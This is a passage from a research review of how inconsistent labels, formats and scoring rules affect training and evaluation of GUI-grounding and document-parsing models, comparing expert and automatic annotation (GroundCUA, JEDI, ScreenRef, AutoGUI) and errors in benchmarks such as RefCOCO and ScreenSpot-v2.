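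| 3 | Leave out dotted lines and empty rows, and drop tables with a column of currency signs | 103,737 | 46.2 | 41.8 |
| 4 | Canonicalise, and drop two-column tables | 89,825 | 55.1 | 58.9 |
| 5 | Restore many two-column tables | 98,019 | 49.4 | 55.1 |
| 6 | Drop tables that fail quality checks | 97,475 | 50.0 | 64.6 |

Canonicalisation brought the largest gain, 17.1 points on the corrected test set. It also added 8.9 points on the original test set, whose labels had not gone through the procedure, so the benefit was not limited to tests that used exactly the same rules.

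Some of the gain may have other causes. Stage 4 removed the ambiguous two-column tables, and accuracy fell by 4 to 6 points when many of them returned in stage 5. From stage 4 onwards, the labels also marked which cells were headers, so the models had more to learn from.

The last stage gives a reason to be cautious about all these figures. It removed only 544 tables, about 0.6% of the data, yet the score rose by 9.5 points on the corrected test set and by 0.6 points on the original. Removing so few tables is unlikely to have had such a large effect, and with one training run for each stage, some of the difference is probably chance. The gain from canonicalisation is larger and appears on both test sets, so it is more credible, but its exact size is uncertain.

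### Swiping, scrolling and typing

Datasets for operating phones and websites also record similar actions in different formats. *UIPro* combined several of these datasets. AITW describes a swipe by its start and end points, while AndroidControl records only a direction for a scroll. Mind2Web requires a typing action to include the position of the text box, but GUIAct and WebLINX have no field for it.

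Directions are especially easy to confuse. A finger moving up a phone screen reveals content further down, so one dataset can call the gesture "swipe up" and another "scroll down". Both descriptions are correct, but a model that mixes up the two conventions will move the page the wrong way.

The researchers converted all the recordings to one format. A swipe on a phone looks like this, with the position on a grid from 0 to 1,000:

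```
{"action_type": "swipe", "start": (500, 700), "direction": "up", "distance": "medium"}
```

(Strict JSON would need square brackets around the coordinates.) The distance can be short, medium or long. A program can calculate the direction and distance of an AITW swipe from its two points, but this loses the exact end point. An AndroidControl scroll has neither a start point nor a distance, so the conversion has to supply them.

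Phones, browsers and desktop computers have separate lists of actions. The finished data contains 380,000 phone examples from six sources and 145,000 web examples from three. Even a common format can contain mistakes. In the published list for browsers, the entry for `navigate_forward` gives `navigate_home` as the output. This may be a typo only in the paper, but the same mistake in the training data would be a systematic error.

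To test the common format, the researchers fine-tuned their smaller model on the combined sources with the original formats left in place, and the share of correct steps fell on every benchmark. They then looked at tasks that only the model trained on the common format had completed. The other model did worse mainly because it more often chose the wrong type of action or swiped in the wrong direction.

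This experiment is closer to current practice than the table study because it used a vision-language model. But the model may have had little help telling the formats apart. *UIPro*'s prompts don't list the allowed actions, because the team trained and tested its phone and web versions separately and found shorter prompts more efficient. If the mixed-format run used the same prompts, the model had to infer the expected format from the screenshot and the task. Several of the phone datasets show ordinary Android screens, so the screenshot would often give little indication of the format. Naming the format in each prompt might have avoided much of the loss.

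A second comparison shows larger improvements but is weaker evidence about the format. The larger model predicted 50.9% of AndroidControl's swipes correctly after training on the combined data, compared with 22.6% after training on AndroidControl alone. Accuracy on the "wait" action rose about as much, from 43.6% to 73.4%. No other dataset in the mix contains that action, so a shared definition can't explain the gain. The researchers attribute it to training on a wider range of screens, which may also explain much of the gain on swipes.

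### Missing categories

Datasets can also differ in which kinds of object they label. *Advanced Layout Analysis Models for Docling* (2025) describes detectors that find 17 kinds of element on a page, including forms, checkboxes and pairs of field names and values. DocLayNet, a dataset of 80,863 pages that the team wanted to combine with other data, labels only 11 of the 17. A form on a DocLayNet page has no form label, which is correct under DocLayNet's rules. In the combined dataset, the missing label is an error that trains the detector to ignore forms.

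The team trained another detector on a small set of pages with all 17 kinds labelled, then used it to search DocLayNet for the six kinds that dataset doesn't label. They excluded the pages where it probably found one, which also discarded all the correct labels on those pages.

### Same content, different format

Recent audits of document benchmarks suggest that format conflicts are common. In *PolyOCR-Venus* (2026), Ant Group's GuangJian team checked all 10,000 examples in OCRBench v2, a test of how well models read and interpret text in images. The team revised 2,449, some in more than one way.

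| Reason for the revision | Examples | Typical change |
|---|---|---|
| Inconsistent format | 1,550 | Turn a Python-style record into valid JSON |
| Wrong or incomplete answer | 626 | Correct two swapped field values |
| Unclear question | 584 | State which fields to extract |

In well over half of the revised examples, the team changed the format of the answer without changing its meaning. These examples included 700 tables, 400 charts, 300 sets of matched fields and 150 grounding examples. For tables, they removed styling and kept only the tags that define rows and cells. They also rewrote all 400 English questions about extracting information from documents, because the original wording did not always make clear which fields the answer should contain.

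The team did not measure how these revisions alone affected scores. They changed several scoring rules at the same time and warn against comparing new results with old ones.

Charts leave even more room for disagreement, because the same data can be arranged in a table in several ways. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a benchmark that grades errors by how serious they are, gives zero severity to swapped rows and columns, reordered data series and units written inside the cells. An exact comparison with a single reference table would count all three as errors.

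*RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) compares 16 document-reading systems, most of them vision-language models, on 1,355 pages from the OmniDocBench benchmark. The benchmark stores its annotations as JSON and also provides them in a simple text format called Markdown, so only the format differs between the two versions. Afolabi and Lee ranked the systems against each version and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

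When the scoring program matched the text region by region, the average τ between the two formats was only about 0.33, so nearly a third of the pairs of systems swapped order. When it joined each page into one long string, τ was 0.77. The difference suggests that the rankings changed mainly because the formats divide text into blocks differently. With only 16 systems, these estimates are imprecise. For one comparison, τ was 0.40 with a 95% interval from about −0.04 to 0.77. The rankings also leave out tables and formulas, where formats could differ more.

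*MinerU2.5-Pro* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example from the same benchmark. If the annotation treats a multi-line formula as one block and a model writes it as several, the model's score can fall from full marks to nearly zero. The paper introduces a scoring method that tries different ways of splitting and joining the model's output before comparing it with the annotation. Afolabi and Lee used this method in some of their comparisons, including the one with a τ of 0.40, so it did not remove the disagreement between formats.

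### The gap in the evidence on current models

These document studies mostly concern evaluation, and evidence of how conflicting labels affect training is harder to find. *MinerU2.5-Pro* comes closest to showing this effect. It rebuilt the training data for a 1.2-billion-parameter vision-language model while keeping the model unchanged, and the overall score on OmniDocBench rose from 92.98 to 95.69.

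The researchers ran three different models on each page and generally accepted a label when two of them agreed. After trying automatic corrections, they sent the hardest remaining cases to people. But they also increased the main training set from 6.9 million to 65.5 million examples and added a GRPO stage. The first training stage, which used the larger dataset, contributed 1.31 points. Further training that included 192,000 difficult examples labelled by experts added 0.96, and GRPO added 0.45. Wang and colleagues describe the GRPO stage as a way to align the format and structure of the model's output, but it also directly rewarded the model for higher scores on the benchmark's measures. None of the three figures isolates the effect of more accurate or more consistent labels.

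Agreement between models is also an imperfect test of whether a label is right when conventions differ. Three models could all read a table correctly but split its headings differently, so comparing their outputs could classify an easy table as hard. If two models had learned the same convention from similar training data, their agreement would favour that convention even if it did not suit the task.

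There is some evidence from classification that retraining with corrected labels narrows the accuracy gap between test sets. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examined a dataset of scanned documents sorted by type. LayoutLMv3, a model that uses both the text and the appearance of a page, was 11.1 points less accurate on a second test set than on the dataset's own. After the researchers corrected the labels and retrained the model, the gap was at most 0.3 points. For seven image-only models, the gap shrank from 21.6–27.9 points to 9.0–19.7 points.

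With the original labels, four vision-language models not trained on the dataset showed the opposite pattern: they were 36.1 to 40.7 points more accurate on the second test set. That set may have been easier for them, but the contrast also fits the idea that trained models score higher by repeating a dataset's mistakes. However, the corrections concerned wrong labels, and choosing a document's type is much simpler than reproducing its structure.

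None of these document studies trains a current vision-language model on conflicting and aligned versions of the same labels while keeping everything else fixed, so the size of the effect in the table study may not carry over to these models. The Table Transformer can learn a convention only from its training examples, whereas a vision-language model can also receive the rule in the prompt, such as "put each heading in one cell that spans all its columns". Stating each dataset's rule in the training prompts could reduce the conflict without relabelling the data, provided that the model learns to follow the rule.

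Format differences can also be handled during reinforcement learning. *PolyOCR-Venus* converts the model's answer to a standard form before calculating the reward, so harmless differences, such as those in spacing or field names, don't count as errors. The conversion deliberately doesn't correct missing fields, invalid coordinates or incorrect structure. It therefore can't resolve a disagreement over whether "Sales" should occupy one cell or two, because someone first has to decide which structure is correct.

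## Expert annotation compared with automatic annotation

One way to get consistent labels is to train people in a single set of rules and pay them to label every screen. Feizi and colleagues did this for GroundCUA in November 2025. They concluded that high-quality data improves desktop grounding more than volume does, because their models outscored models trained on more than ten times as much automatically labelled data. But GroundCUA also differs from the automatic datasets in its screens, the number of elements on each screen and the wording of its instructions, so more accurate labels are only one possible reason for its higher scores. By October 2026, a machine-labelled dataset had overtaken GroundCUA.

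### 3.56 million boxes drawn by hand

The researchers hired a data-labelling company, which assigned about 70 people to the project, including annotators, quality specialists and managers. All the annotators had a degree in a technical field and had labelled data before. They trained on the applications and the labelling guidelines, which the researchers had refined during a pilot phase.

Annotators invented everyday tasks for 87 open-source desktop applications, such as drafting a document or running a simulation, and carried out more than 10,000 of them while software recorded the screen. The team took keyframes from each recording, which show the screen just before a click or keystroke changed it. Annotators drew a box around every visible element in each keyframe and typed its name or text, or a summary if the text was long. Quality specialists reviewed the boxes, and the researchers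 cross-checked them and ran validation scripts.

The resulting dataset has about 56,000 screenshots and 3.56 million boxes, an average of 64 per screenshot. Drawing boxes directly on the screenshot avoids both gaps in accessibility trees and mismatches between code and image.

A model still wrote most of the instructions. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had about 900,000 elements. For many of these, they gave Qwen2.5-VL-72B the screenshot, the element's box and name, and the application's name, and asked for a description or a command. They used fixed templates for other instructions, such as those that locate an element by its neighbour. Of the 700,000 instructions in the final training set, half refer to the element directly, 35% describe its function and 15% describe its position relative to something else.

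Three people from outside the research team checked 100 of these instructions and judged 4 wrong by majority vote. Because the sample is small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 10%. They checked whether each instruction described its element, not how accurately the boxes were drawn.

In a later experiment, the researchers collected training examples that their fine-tuned model got wrong, to use for reinforcement learning. Many had inconsistent labels or several valid answers. As with Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit's filter, selecting failures had concentrated the bad labels, even though experts had drawn the boxes. Training on 10,000 fresh examples worked better than training on these failures.

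### Equal amounts of data

In the fairest test of GroundCUA, Feizi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B separately on 100,000 examples from each of five datasets, with identical settings. The datasets were GroundCUA, UGround, the desktop part of OS-Atlas, Aguvis and the largely synthetic JEDI. Training on GroundCUA gave the highest average score across ScreenSpot-Pro, ScreenSpot-v2, OSWorld-G and MMBench-GUI, which covers desktops, phones and the web. The paper plots these averages without giving the numbers, but in a separate experiment on data size, the same model averaged 64.1 after training on 100,000 GroundCUA examples, up from 52.3 before.

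They printed full results for a smaller test that used reinforcement learning on 10,000 examples from each of four datasets.

| Training data | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | ScreenSpot-v2 | MMBench-GUI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.0 | 37.4 | 81.8 | 60.8 | 52.3 |
| OS-Atlas | 30.4 | 46.4 | 62.0 | 67.7 | 51.6 |
| Aguvis | 31.2 | 45.6 | 86.0 | 67.0 | 57.5 |
| UGround | 33.6 | 43.8 | 89.0 | 68.8 | 58.8 |
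| GroundCUA | 36.8 | 48.8 | 88.9 | 70.5 | 61.3 |

GroundCUA leads UGround by 2.5 points on average, and most of that lead comes from the two desktop benchmarks. On ScreenSpot-v2, which mixes phones, web pages and desktops, UGround's automatically labelled web data did just as well. The OS-Atlas score on that benchmark, 62.0, is 20 points below the untrained model's, while the other three scores rose. A fault in that training run seems a more likely cause than the labels.

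The researchers also gave each of the five models fine-tuned on 100,000 examples further training on 10,000 GroundCUA examples. The model first fine-tuned on GroundCUA improved least, which they attribute to its having fewer errors left to correct. But GroundCUA's screens and instructions were new to the other four models, so those models had more to learn from the added data, whatever the quality of their earlier labels.

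### Same boxes, different instructions

GroundCUA's screenshots are far more crowded than those in competing datasets, so the datasets differ even when they have the same number of examples.

| Dataset | Labelled elements | Screenshots | Elements per screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas | 14.5 million | 1.85 million | 7.8 |
| UGround | 9 million | 773,000 | 11.6 |
| JEDI | 4 million | 575,000 | 7.0 |
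| Aguvis | 3.8 million | 452,000 | 8.5 |
| GroundCUA | 3.56 million | 56,000 | 64.1 |

GroundCUA's elements are also smaller, and all of its screens come from desktop software. Training on it gives a model more examples of the dense toolbars that appear in ScreenSpot-Pro. Those examples would help even if the labels in every dataset were perfect.

The wording of the instructions can matter more than the choice of dataset. Feizi and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B model on 100,000 GroundCUA examples of one instruction type at a time. The model averaged 63.9 on the four benchmarks when the instructions described an element's function, and 53.7 when they described its position relative to other elements. The same annotators drew the boxes for both instruction types, yet the 10.2-point gap is four times GroundCUA's lead over UGround in the previous table.

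In an experiment with automatic labels, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025, *AutoGUI*) trained a model on each of three versions of a 125,000-example dataset. The versions differed only in the text attached to each interface element. Accuracy on ScreenSpot was 17.0% with the element's HTML code, 23.8% with a short label and 27.0% with a full sentence about its function.

The published comparisons all change the screens and the labels together, so they don't isolate the effect of label quality. A direct test would train one model on GroundCUA and another on the same screenshots, with instructions written the same way but with boxes and names from an element detector instead of human annotators. Any difference between the two models would come from the boxes and names.

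### 700,000 examples against nine million

The claim that quality beats quantity rests mainly on a comparison with JEDI. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, built JEDI from 4 million new examples. They collected icons from code repositories, websites and program files. For larger components such as sliders, they used language models to rewrite sample code from standard interface libraries, then rendered the result and read the positions from the code. Whole-screen layouts came from design templates, in which the designer had specified each box, and from real screenshots labelled by the detector OmniParser.

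They added 2.6 million examples of impossible requests by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. They also added older datasets, including OS-Atlas, after removing labels that disagreed with the predictions of the model UI-TARS-72B. Feizi and colleagues put the total at 9 million.

Many of JEDI's labels should be very accurate, because a program that draws a slider has the slider's exact coordinates. Feizi and colleagues criticise JEDI mainly because its screens are simpler than real desktop software. The comparison with GroundCUA is at least as much about realism as about annotation errors.

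The researchers call their own models GroundNext. GroundNext-7B and JEDI-7B both start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table also includes GTA1-7B, which its developers trained on public data filtered with a detector.

| Model | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | MMBench-GUI | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mean of four | UI-Vision | Mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEDI-7B | 39.5 | 54.1 | 70.4 | 91.7 | 63.9 | 24.8 | 56.1 |
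| GroundNext-7B, fine-tuned | 50.2 | 67.2 | 80.4 | 89.3 | 71.8 | 58.7 | 69.2 |
| GroundNext-7B, after reinforcement learning | 52.9 | 67.7 | 81.1 | 90.4 | 73.0 | 60.3 | 70.5 |
| GTA1-7B | 50.1 | 67.7 | 79.4 | 92.4 | 72.4 | 25.7 | 63.1 |

After fine-tuning, GroundNext-7B leads JEDI-7B by an average of 13.1 points across the five benchmarks, but by only 7.9 without UI-Vision. UI-Vision is a poor test here because it and GroundCUA came from the same collection of recorded tasks (Nayak, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *CUA-Suite*). Feizi and colleagues tried to limit the overlap, and they treat UI-Vision as a test on familiar material. Xie, Tian and colleagues left UI-Vision out of their dataset comparison because GroundCUA contains many of its images.

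The effect of this familiarity shows up as the training set grows. Increasing the 3B model's training set from 100,000 to 700,000 GroundCUA examples raised its UI-Vision score from 29.8 to 58.2, but raised its average on the other four benchmarks only from 64.1 to 68.4. In March 2026, Nayak and colleagues listed 16 models, not including GroundNext. The best of them, with about 32 billion parameters, scored 47.7 on UI-Vision.

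Part of the remaining 7.9 points may also be an artefact. OSWorld-G has an original version of each instruction and a rewritten one that requires no knowledge of the software. Models generally do better on the rewritten version, and JEDI-7B's 54.1 is its score on the originals. The GroundNext paper gives GTA1-7B 67.7 and UI-TARS-1.5-7B 64.2, but Xie, Tian and colleagues list them at 55.1 and 52.8. These gaps of about 12 points suggest that the GroundNext evaluation used the rewritten instructions. If so, and if JEDI-7B would gain as much from them, its average would rise by 3 points and GroundNext's lead would shrink to about 5.

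### Where expert labels seem to help

The scores fit the idea that hand labelling helps most with elements that automatic collection tends to miss, such as icons without text. On ScreenSpot-Pro, GroundNext-7B found 33.6% of icons after fine-tuning, compared with 18.2% for JEDI-7B. Its lead on text elements was about half as large, at 59.9% to 52.6%.

Accuracy also depends on the type of screen. GroundNext-7B did slightly better than JEDI-7B on the desktop icons in ScreenSpot-v2 (90.0% vs. 87.9%) but clearly worse on the web icons (74.9% vs. 84.2%). GroundCUA contains no web or phone data, and expert labels for desktop software did not make up for that.

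Reinforcement learning on another 10,000 examples added only 1.2 points to GroundNext-7B's average on the four benchmarks. The researchers used RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group. They suggest that fine-tuning on good data had left little for reinforcement learning to correct.

They also describe over half of the remaining errors as near misses, but they define a near miss generously, as any click within 10% of the greatest possible distance from the box. For a small target on a 1,920×1,080 screen, that is at least about 110 pixels. A click that far from a 24-pixel bell icon could easily land on a different button.

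GTA1-7B comes within 0.6 points of GroundNext-7B on the four benchmarks without using GroundCUA data, so expert desktop labels are not the only way to reach this level. But its performance can't be credited to automatic labelling alone. It started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which already averaged 69.5 in Feizi and colleagues' tests, and Xie, Deng and colleagues describe the UI-TARS models as relying on manually annotated data. The filtered public data raised that average by about 3 points.

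Better grounding scores also did not lead to more completed tasks. GroundNext-3B led JEDI-7B by 6 points on the four grounding benchmarks. On OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a system can finish whole jobs on a computer running Ubuntu, GroundNext-3B completed 50.6% of 361 tasks and JEDI-7B completed 51.0%, a difference of one or two tasks. In both systems, OpenAI's o3 planned the steps and the grounding model found each target, so planning errors may have limited both. Matching JEDI-7B is still a good result for GroundCUA, because GroundNext-3B is less than half the size.

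### Working out what a button does by clicking it

Automatic collection can also use information that a single screenshot doesn't contain. To describe what an element does, the *AutoGUI* pipeline interacts with it and observes the result. A script opens a web page or an Android emulator and takes up to ten random steps on each web page, saving the accessibility tree before and after each step. A program then lists the differences between the two trees, and the language model Llama-3-70B infers the element's function from them. If five new links appear after a click on "Community", the model describes the element as opening a menu. If the click leads to a new page, the model summarises both pages and infers the function by comparing the summaries.

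Several checks follow the data through the pipeline:

1. Simple rules remove blank pages, pages that are still loading and elements that lie outside the screen.
2. Llama-3-70B scores how clearly the change reveals the element's function, and the pipeline drops the lowest-scoring 30%.
3. After the description is written, Llama-3-70B and a second model, Mistral-7B, each rate how well it fits the element from 0 to 3. The pipeline keeps it only if both give a 3.

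Li and colleagues compared the pipeline with a trained human annotator on 145 examples, 46 of which were invalid, for instance because a page had failed to load. They measured the share of correct descriptions among the examples that each annotator did not reject.

| Annotator | Correct |
|---|---|
| Person | 95.5% |
| Llama-3-70B, no checks | 64.5% |
| With rules | 83.1% |
| With rules and rejection by a model | 94.4% |
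| With one verifying model as well | 96.0% |
| With two verifying models | 96.7% |

The pipeline did about as well as the human annotator, but the comparison is small. The 1.2-point difference is roughly one example out of 99 valid ones. The only human annotator was a student, and the researchers judged the answers themselves.

The large improvement from the checks also depends on how many invalid examples the researchers put in the test. Only 99 of the 145 examples were valid, so if every description of an invalid example counts as wrong, an annotator without checks could score at most 68%. On that assumption, Llama-3-70B's score of 64.5% means it described about 94% of the valid examples correctly. Most of the later gain came from rejecting invalid examples.

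The test covers only descriptions, and the boxes came from the page's code. A description can be perfect even when the box is 15 pixels off, so the result does not show that automatic labels are as accurate as expert ones overall. It does suggest that people have little advantage in writing instructions, which is consistent with GroundCUA's use of a model for that step.

The finished dataset contains about 704,000 tasks. Fine-tuning on it raised the ScreenSpot accuracy of SliME-8B, an older vision-language model, from 13.0% to 44.0%. Increasing the data from 125,000 examples to 702,000 still improved accuracy.

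### Machine labels overtake GroundCUA

Automatic labels gave better results in the most recent comparison. In October 2026, Xie, Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on three public datasets: GroundCUA, ScaleCUA and their own ScreenRef, which has 633,000 examples and no human annotation.

| Training data | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | MMBench-GUI | ScreenSpot-v2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
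| None | 49.9 | 54.8 | 81.3 | 91.7 | 69.4 |
| ScaleCUA | 52.8 | 61.7 | 83.6 | 93.6 | 72.9 |
| GroundCUA | 58.5 | 59.6 | 84.9 | 91.9 | 73.7 |
| ScreenRef | 62.4 | 64.9 | 84.5 | 93.9 | 76.4 |

Just under half of ScreenRef comes from page code and accessibility trees. A detector filters these examples, and a vision-language model then checks them. The rest comes from tutorial videos. A program finds moments when part of the screen changes and takes a frame from before and after each change. GPT-5.5 writes the instruction from both frames and the transcript, and Qwen3.7-Plus predicts the position of the target. If Qwen's confidence is below 0.95, Claude Opus 5 predicts the position instead, and the pipeline discards the example if that confidence is also too low.

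ScreenRef covers phones, web pages and desktops, which could explain its lead over GroundCUA on ScreenSpot-v2. Unlike GroundCUA, it also contains impossible requests, which make up 54 of OSWorld-G's 564 examples. Neither difference explains the 3.9-point lead on ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests the professional desktop software that GroundCUA was designed for. The researchers credit ScreenRef's variety and annotation accuracy, but they don't report an error rate that would separate the two effects. They also tuned the settings for each dataset themselves, so an independent replication would be useful.

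Much of the change between the two studies is in the quality of the labelling models. *AutoGUI* relied on Llama-3-70B, which can process text but not images. ScreenRef's labels come from much stronger models that can process the screen image directly, so a small model trained on those labels partly learns to imitate the larger ones. The larger models may themselves have been trained on human labels. *Mobile-Agent-v3.5* (2026) also uses models to generate the screenshots, producing images of professional software from labelled elements and reference designs, with repeated checks and corrections.

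Better base models also gain less from any of these datasets. Fine-tuning on GroundCUA raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average on the four benchmarks by about 15 points, from 56.6 to 71.8, but raised the newer Qwen3-VL-8B's average by 4.3 points. Qwen3-VL-32B, a general model with no extra grounding training, averages 73.5, slightly more than GroundNext-7B, although it is over four times as large. In late 2025, the general model Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.9% of OSWorld-Verified tasks without a separate grounding model, compared with 50.6% for o3 with GroundNext-3B.

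### The cost of expert labels

Feizi and colleagues acknowledge that time and cost limit how far hand annotation can scale. They report that each task took 60 to 90 minutes, including quality checks, but don't publish a total. If this covers labelling as well as recording, 10,000 tasks took 10,000 to 15,000 hours, or roughly six to eight years of full-time work for one person.

Almost all of that time went into the labels. The recordings last about 55 hours in total, according to Nayak and colleagues, or 20 seconds per task. Labelling the 3.56 million boxes took an average of 10 to 15 seconds per box. But screens from the same program repeat the same toolbars, and only about 900,000 elements remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. The work therefore averaged 40 to 60 seconds per distinct element. Labelling only the new elements on each screen could have saved much of this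 time, but the screens would not have been completely labelled.

More careful annotation takes far longer. For OSWorld-G, people who knew the software well wrote each instruction, drew the box, tested unclear cases in the real program and went through several rounds of checking. Xie, Deng and colleagues report an average of about half an hour per example, or some 280 hours for the whole benchmark. At that rate, GroundCUA's 700,000 training instructions would have taken 350,000 hours, so this level of care is practical for a test set but not for a training set of that size.

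Published costs for automatic labelling are even scarcer. Li and colleagues say that their pipeline costs substantially less than traditional methods but give no figure. Larger datasets also take longer to train on. Fine-tuning JEDI-7B took about 30 hours on 64 H100 processors, or about 1,920 processor-hours. Anyone who trains a new model on the same data needs a similar amount of processor time again, whereas annotators only need to be paid once.

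Developers can also combine the two kinds of label by training mostly on automatic labels and finishing with expert ones. *GUICrafter* trains first on automatically collected elements and then on human-annotated tasks, and it outperforms earlier reinforcement learning methods that used the same amount of human annotation. Xie, Tian and colleagues used the same order, fine-tuning their model on ScreenRef and then training it further on 12,000 GroundCUA examples. The second stage raised the model's average on the four benchmarks from 76.4 to 77.8.

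At 10 to 15 seconds per box, drawing 12,000 boxes would take only 33 to 50 hours. Whether experts need to draw them is less clear, because the researchers also changed the training method in the stage that used expert boxes and did not test the new method with 12,000 machine-labelled examples.

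## Errors in test sets and in scoring rules

ScreenRef led GroundCUA by an average of 2.7 points, a difference that is hard to interpret if the test labels are unreliable. A wrong test label can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong or an incorrect one to be marked right, though it doesn't change the model. A scoring rule can cause the same mistakes even when every label is accurate. On ScreenSpot-v2, the effect of these mistakes on scores is now about as large as the typical difference between leading models.

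### Faulty examples in RefCOCO and ScreenSpot

RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, which date from 2015 and 2016, test whether a model can find the object in a photograph from a phrase such as "far left person". Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Referring Expression Comprehension Evaluation in the Era of Large Multimodal Models*, checked the validation and test examples by hand. They found phrases that fitted several objects, phrases that didn't match the boxed object, and inaccurate boxes. They then removed the faulty examples and tested four models again. The last two columns of the table give the accuracy of CogVLM-Grounding, the best of the four.

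| Test set | Examples | Faulty | Accuracy on all examples | Accuracy without faulty ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 21,586 | 3,054 (14%) | 92.4 | 94.6 |
| RefCOCO+ | 21,373 | 5,201 (24%) | 88.6 | 91.4 |
| RefCOCOg | 14,498 | 675 (5%) | 90.7 | 92.4 |

All the models gained between 1.6 and 3.1 points, and their order stayed the same on each test set. Removing a quarter of RefCOCO+ changed the scores so little because a faulty example doesn't always produce a wrong score. If a phrase fits two people, a model still gets credit when it happens to choose the one with the box. Judging by the two accuracy figures, CogVLM-Grounding's answers matched the label on about 80% of the faulty RefCOCO+ examples.

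Chen and colleagues also tested one model, OFA-L, with and without fine-tuning on each dataset. On RefCOCO, the fine-tuned version was 4 points more accurate on the clean examples and, by the same calculation, 8 points more accurate on the faulty ones. It may have learned the annotators' habits, such as which of two similar people they usually meant. But the larger gain is only weak evidence of this, because the faulty examples left more room for improvement.

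ScreenSpot had similar problems. Wu and colleagues found misspelled instructions, instructions for elements that weren't on the screen, questions with several valid answers, near-duplicate questions and wrong boxes. They changed 144 of the 1,272 questions (11.3%) and released the result as ScreenSpot-v2. Web questions needed the most changes (63 of 436), followed by phone questions (53 of 502) and desktop questions (28 of 334).

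Both sizes of their own model scored about 1.7 points higher on the new version. The average score of an older model, SeeClick, fell from 53.4 to 52.7 across the six question categories. These changes don't isolate the effect of label errors, because some of the questions are new and may be easier or harder than the ones they replaced.

Researchers still use the old test sets. *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (Wu, Bolucu and colleagues, March 2026) evaluated a new method on all three RefCOCO sets. Pantazopoulos and Özyiğit (2025) reported results on both versions of ScreenSpot, whose scores are not interchangeable, and *UIPro* used the original.

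### Clicks that miss the box but do the right thing

ScreenSpot-v2 corrected individual questions but kept the rule that a click is correct only if it falls inside one annotated box. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Click, Wrong Box*, argue that this rule is incomplete even when the box is right, because clicking elsewhere can have the same effect. For example, a page that lists changes to a program may show the same author's name in every row, and each name opens the same profile. Similarly, clicking the label beside a text field often puts the cursor in the field.

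They therefore define a correct click by its outcome. If s is the state of the page and o(s, p) is what happens after a click at point p, the correct region for a target with box b is

E(s, b) = {p : o(s, p) = o_b}

where o_b is the most common outcome of clicks inside the box, leaving out clicks that do nothing. Point-in-box scoring uses b in place of E. It rejects correct clicks outside the box and accepts clicks on any part of the box that doesn't respond.

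To find these regions, the researchers wrote a program that clicks on a page in a real browser and records the result, which might be a link to another page, a new window, a request to change data, a dialog or a visible change on the page. The program blocks requests that would leave the page or change anything on the server, and it reloads the page after any click that has an effect, so every click starts from the same state.

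The program ran on self-hosted copies of two web applications, Gitea (a site for storing and sharing code) and Oscar (an online shop). It made about 1,000 clicks on each of 94 Gitea pages and 700 on each of 56 Oscar pages. The box differed noticeably from the correct region for 17.7% of the working elements on Gitea and 31.2% of those on Oscar. Most of these elements had a duplicate elsewhere on the page, as with a product's picture and its title. Unresponsive areas inside the box were much rarer, and on Gitea only 2.6% of boxes had an unresponsive area of 10% or more.

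Different actions can have the same outcome. When the researchers checked 30 of the Gitea elements by hand, they found two false positives. In one, the "Delete" links for three different labels opened the same confirmation dialog, so the program treated three separate actions as one.

The researchers then had three strong models find elements on these pages and executed the clicks. The instructions followed a template, such as "Click the link" followed by the link's text.

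| Model | Gitea, box | Gitea, outcome | Rejected clicks that worked | Oscar, box | Oscar, outcome | Rejected clicks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 82.3 | 84.3 | 20.5% | 91.3 | 93.0 | 34.0% |
| GTA1-7B | 81.1 | 83.2 | 19.9% | 90.1 | 92.6 | 38.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79.7 | 81.9 | 17.6% | 90.3 | 92.3 | 29.7% |

On Gitea, about one in five of the clicks that box scoring rejected did what the instruction asked. On Oscar, about one in three did. Scoring clicks by their effect instead raised accuracy by about 2 points, which is probably an underestimate. For UI-Venus, 130 of 3,586 clicks (3.6%) changed from wrong to right. Other clicks changed from right to wrong, but this happened at about the same rate when the program clicked the exact centre of every box, so most of those losses are probably measurement error.

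Almost all of the improvement came from instructions that matched several elements with the same outcome. On the 193 such Gitea examples, accuracy was 29% to 35% under the box rule and 91% to 100% under the outcome rule. When the matching elements had different outcomes, accuracy stayed near 30% under both rules, so the outcome rule did not simply count any plausible click as correct.

The template's instructions give only a link's text, so they fit every copy of the link. To check whether this caused the ambiguity, the researchers had a language model rewrite each instruction as a task, such as "Go to the admin configuration page". The share of rejected clicks that worked fell from 19.2% to 14.3% on Gitea and stayed at about 34% on Oscar, so the effect didn't depend on the template. Of the 100 rewrites the researchers read, 10 were clearly unsuitable.

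### A blind audit of ScreenSpot-v2

ScreenSpot-v2 contains only screenshots, so Yuan and colleagues could not test clicks by executing them. They took 11 models' clicks that missed the annotated box, merged near-identical ones and judged a random sample of 360 by eye. When judging a click, they saw the screenshot, the instruction, the box and the click, but not which model made it. They counted a click as correct if it hit another part of the same control or a different control with the same function.

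| Type of screen | Clicks judged | Correct | Unclear | Share correct | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 145 | 20 | 6 | 14.4% | 9.5–21.2% |
| Phone | 104 | 1 | 6 | 1.0% | 0.2–5.6% |
| Desktop | 111 | 1 | 5 | 0.9% | 0.2–5.2% |
| All | 360 | 22 | 17 | 6.4% | 4.3–9.5% |

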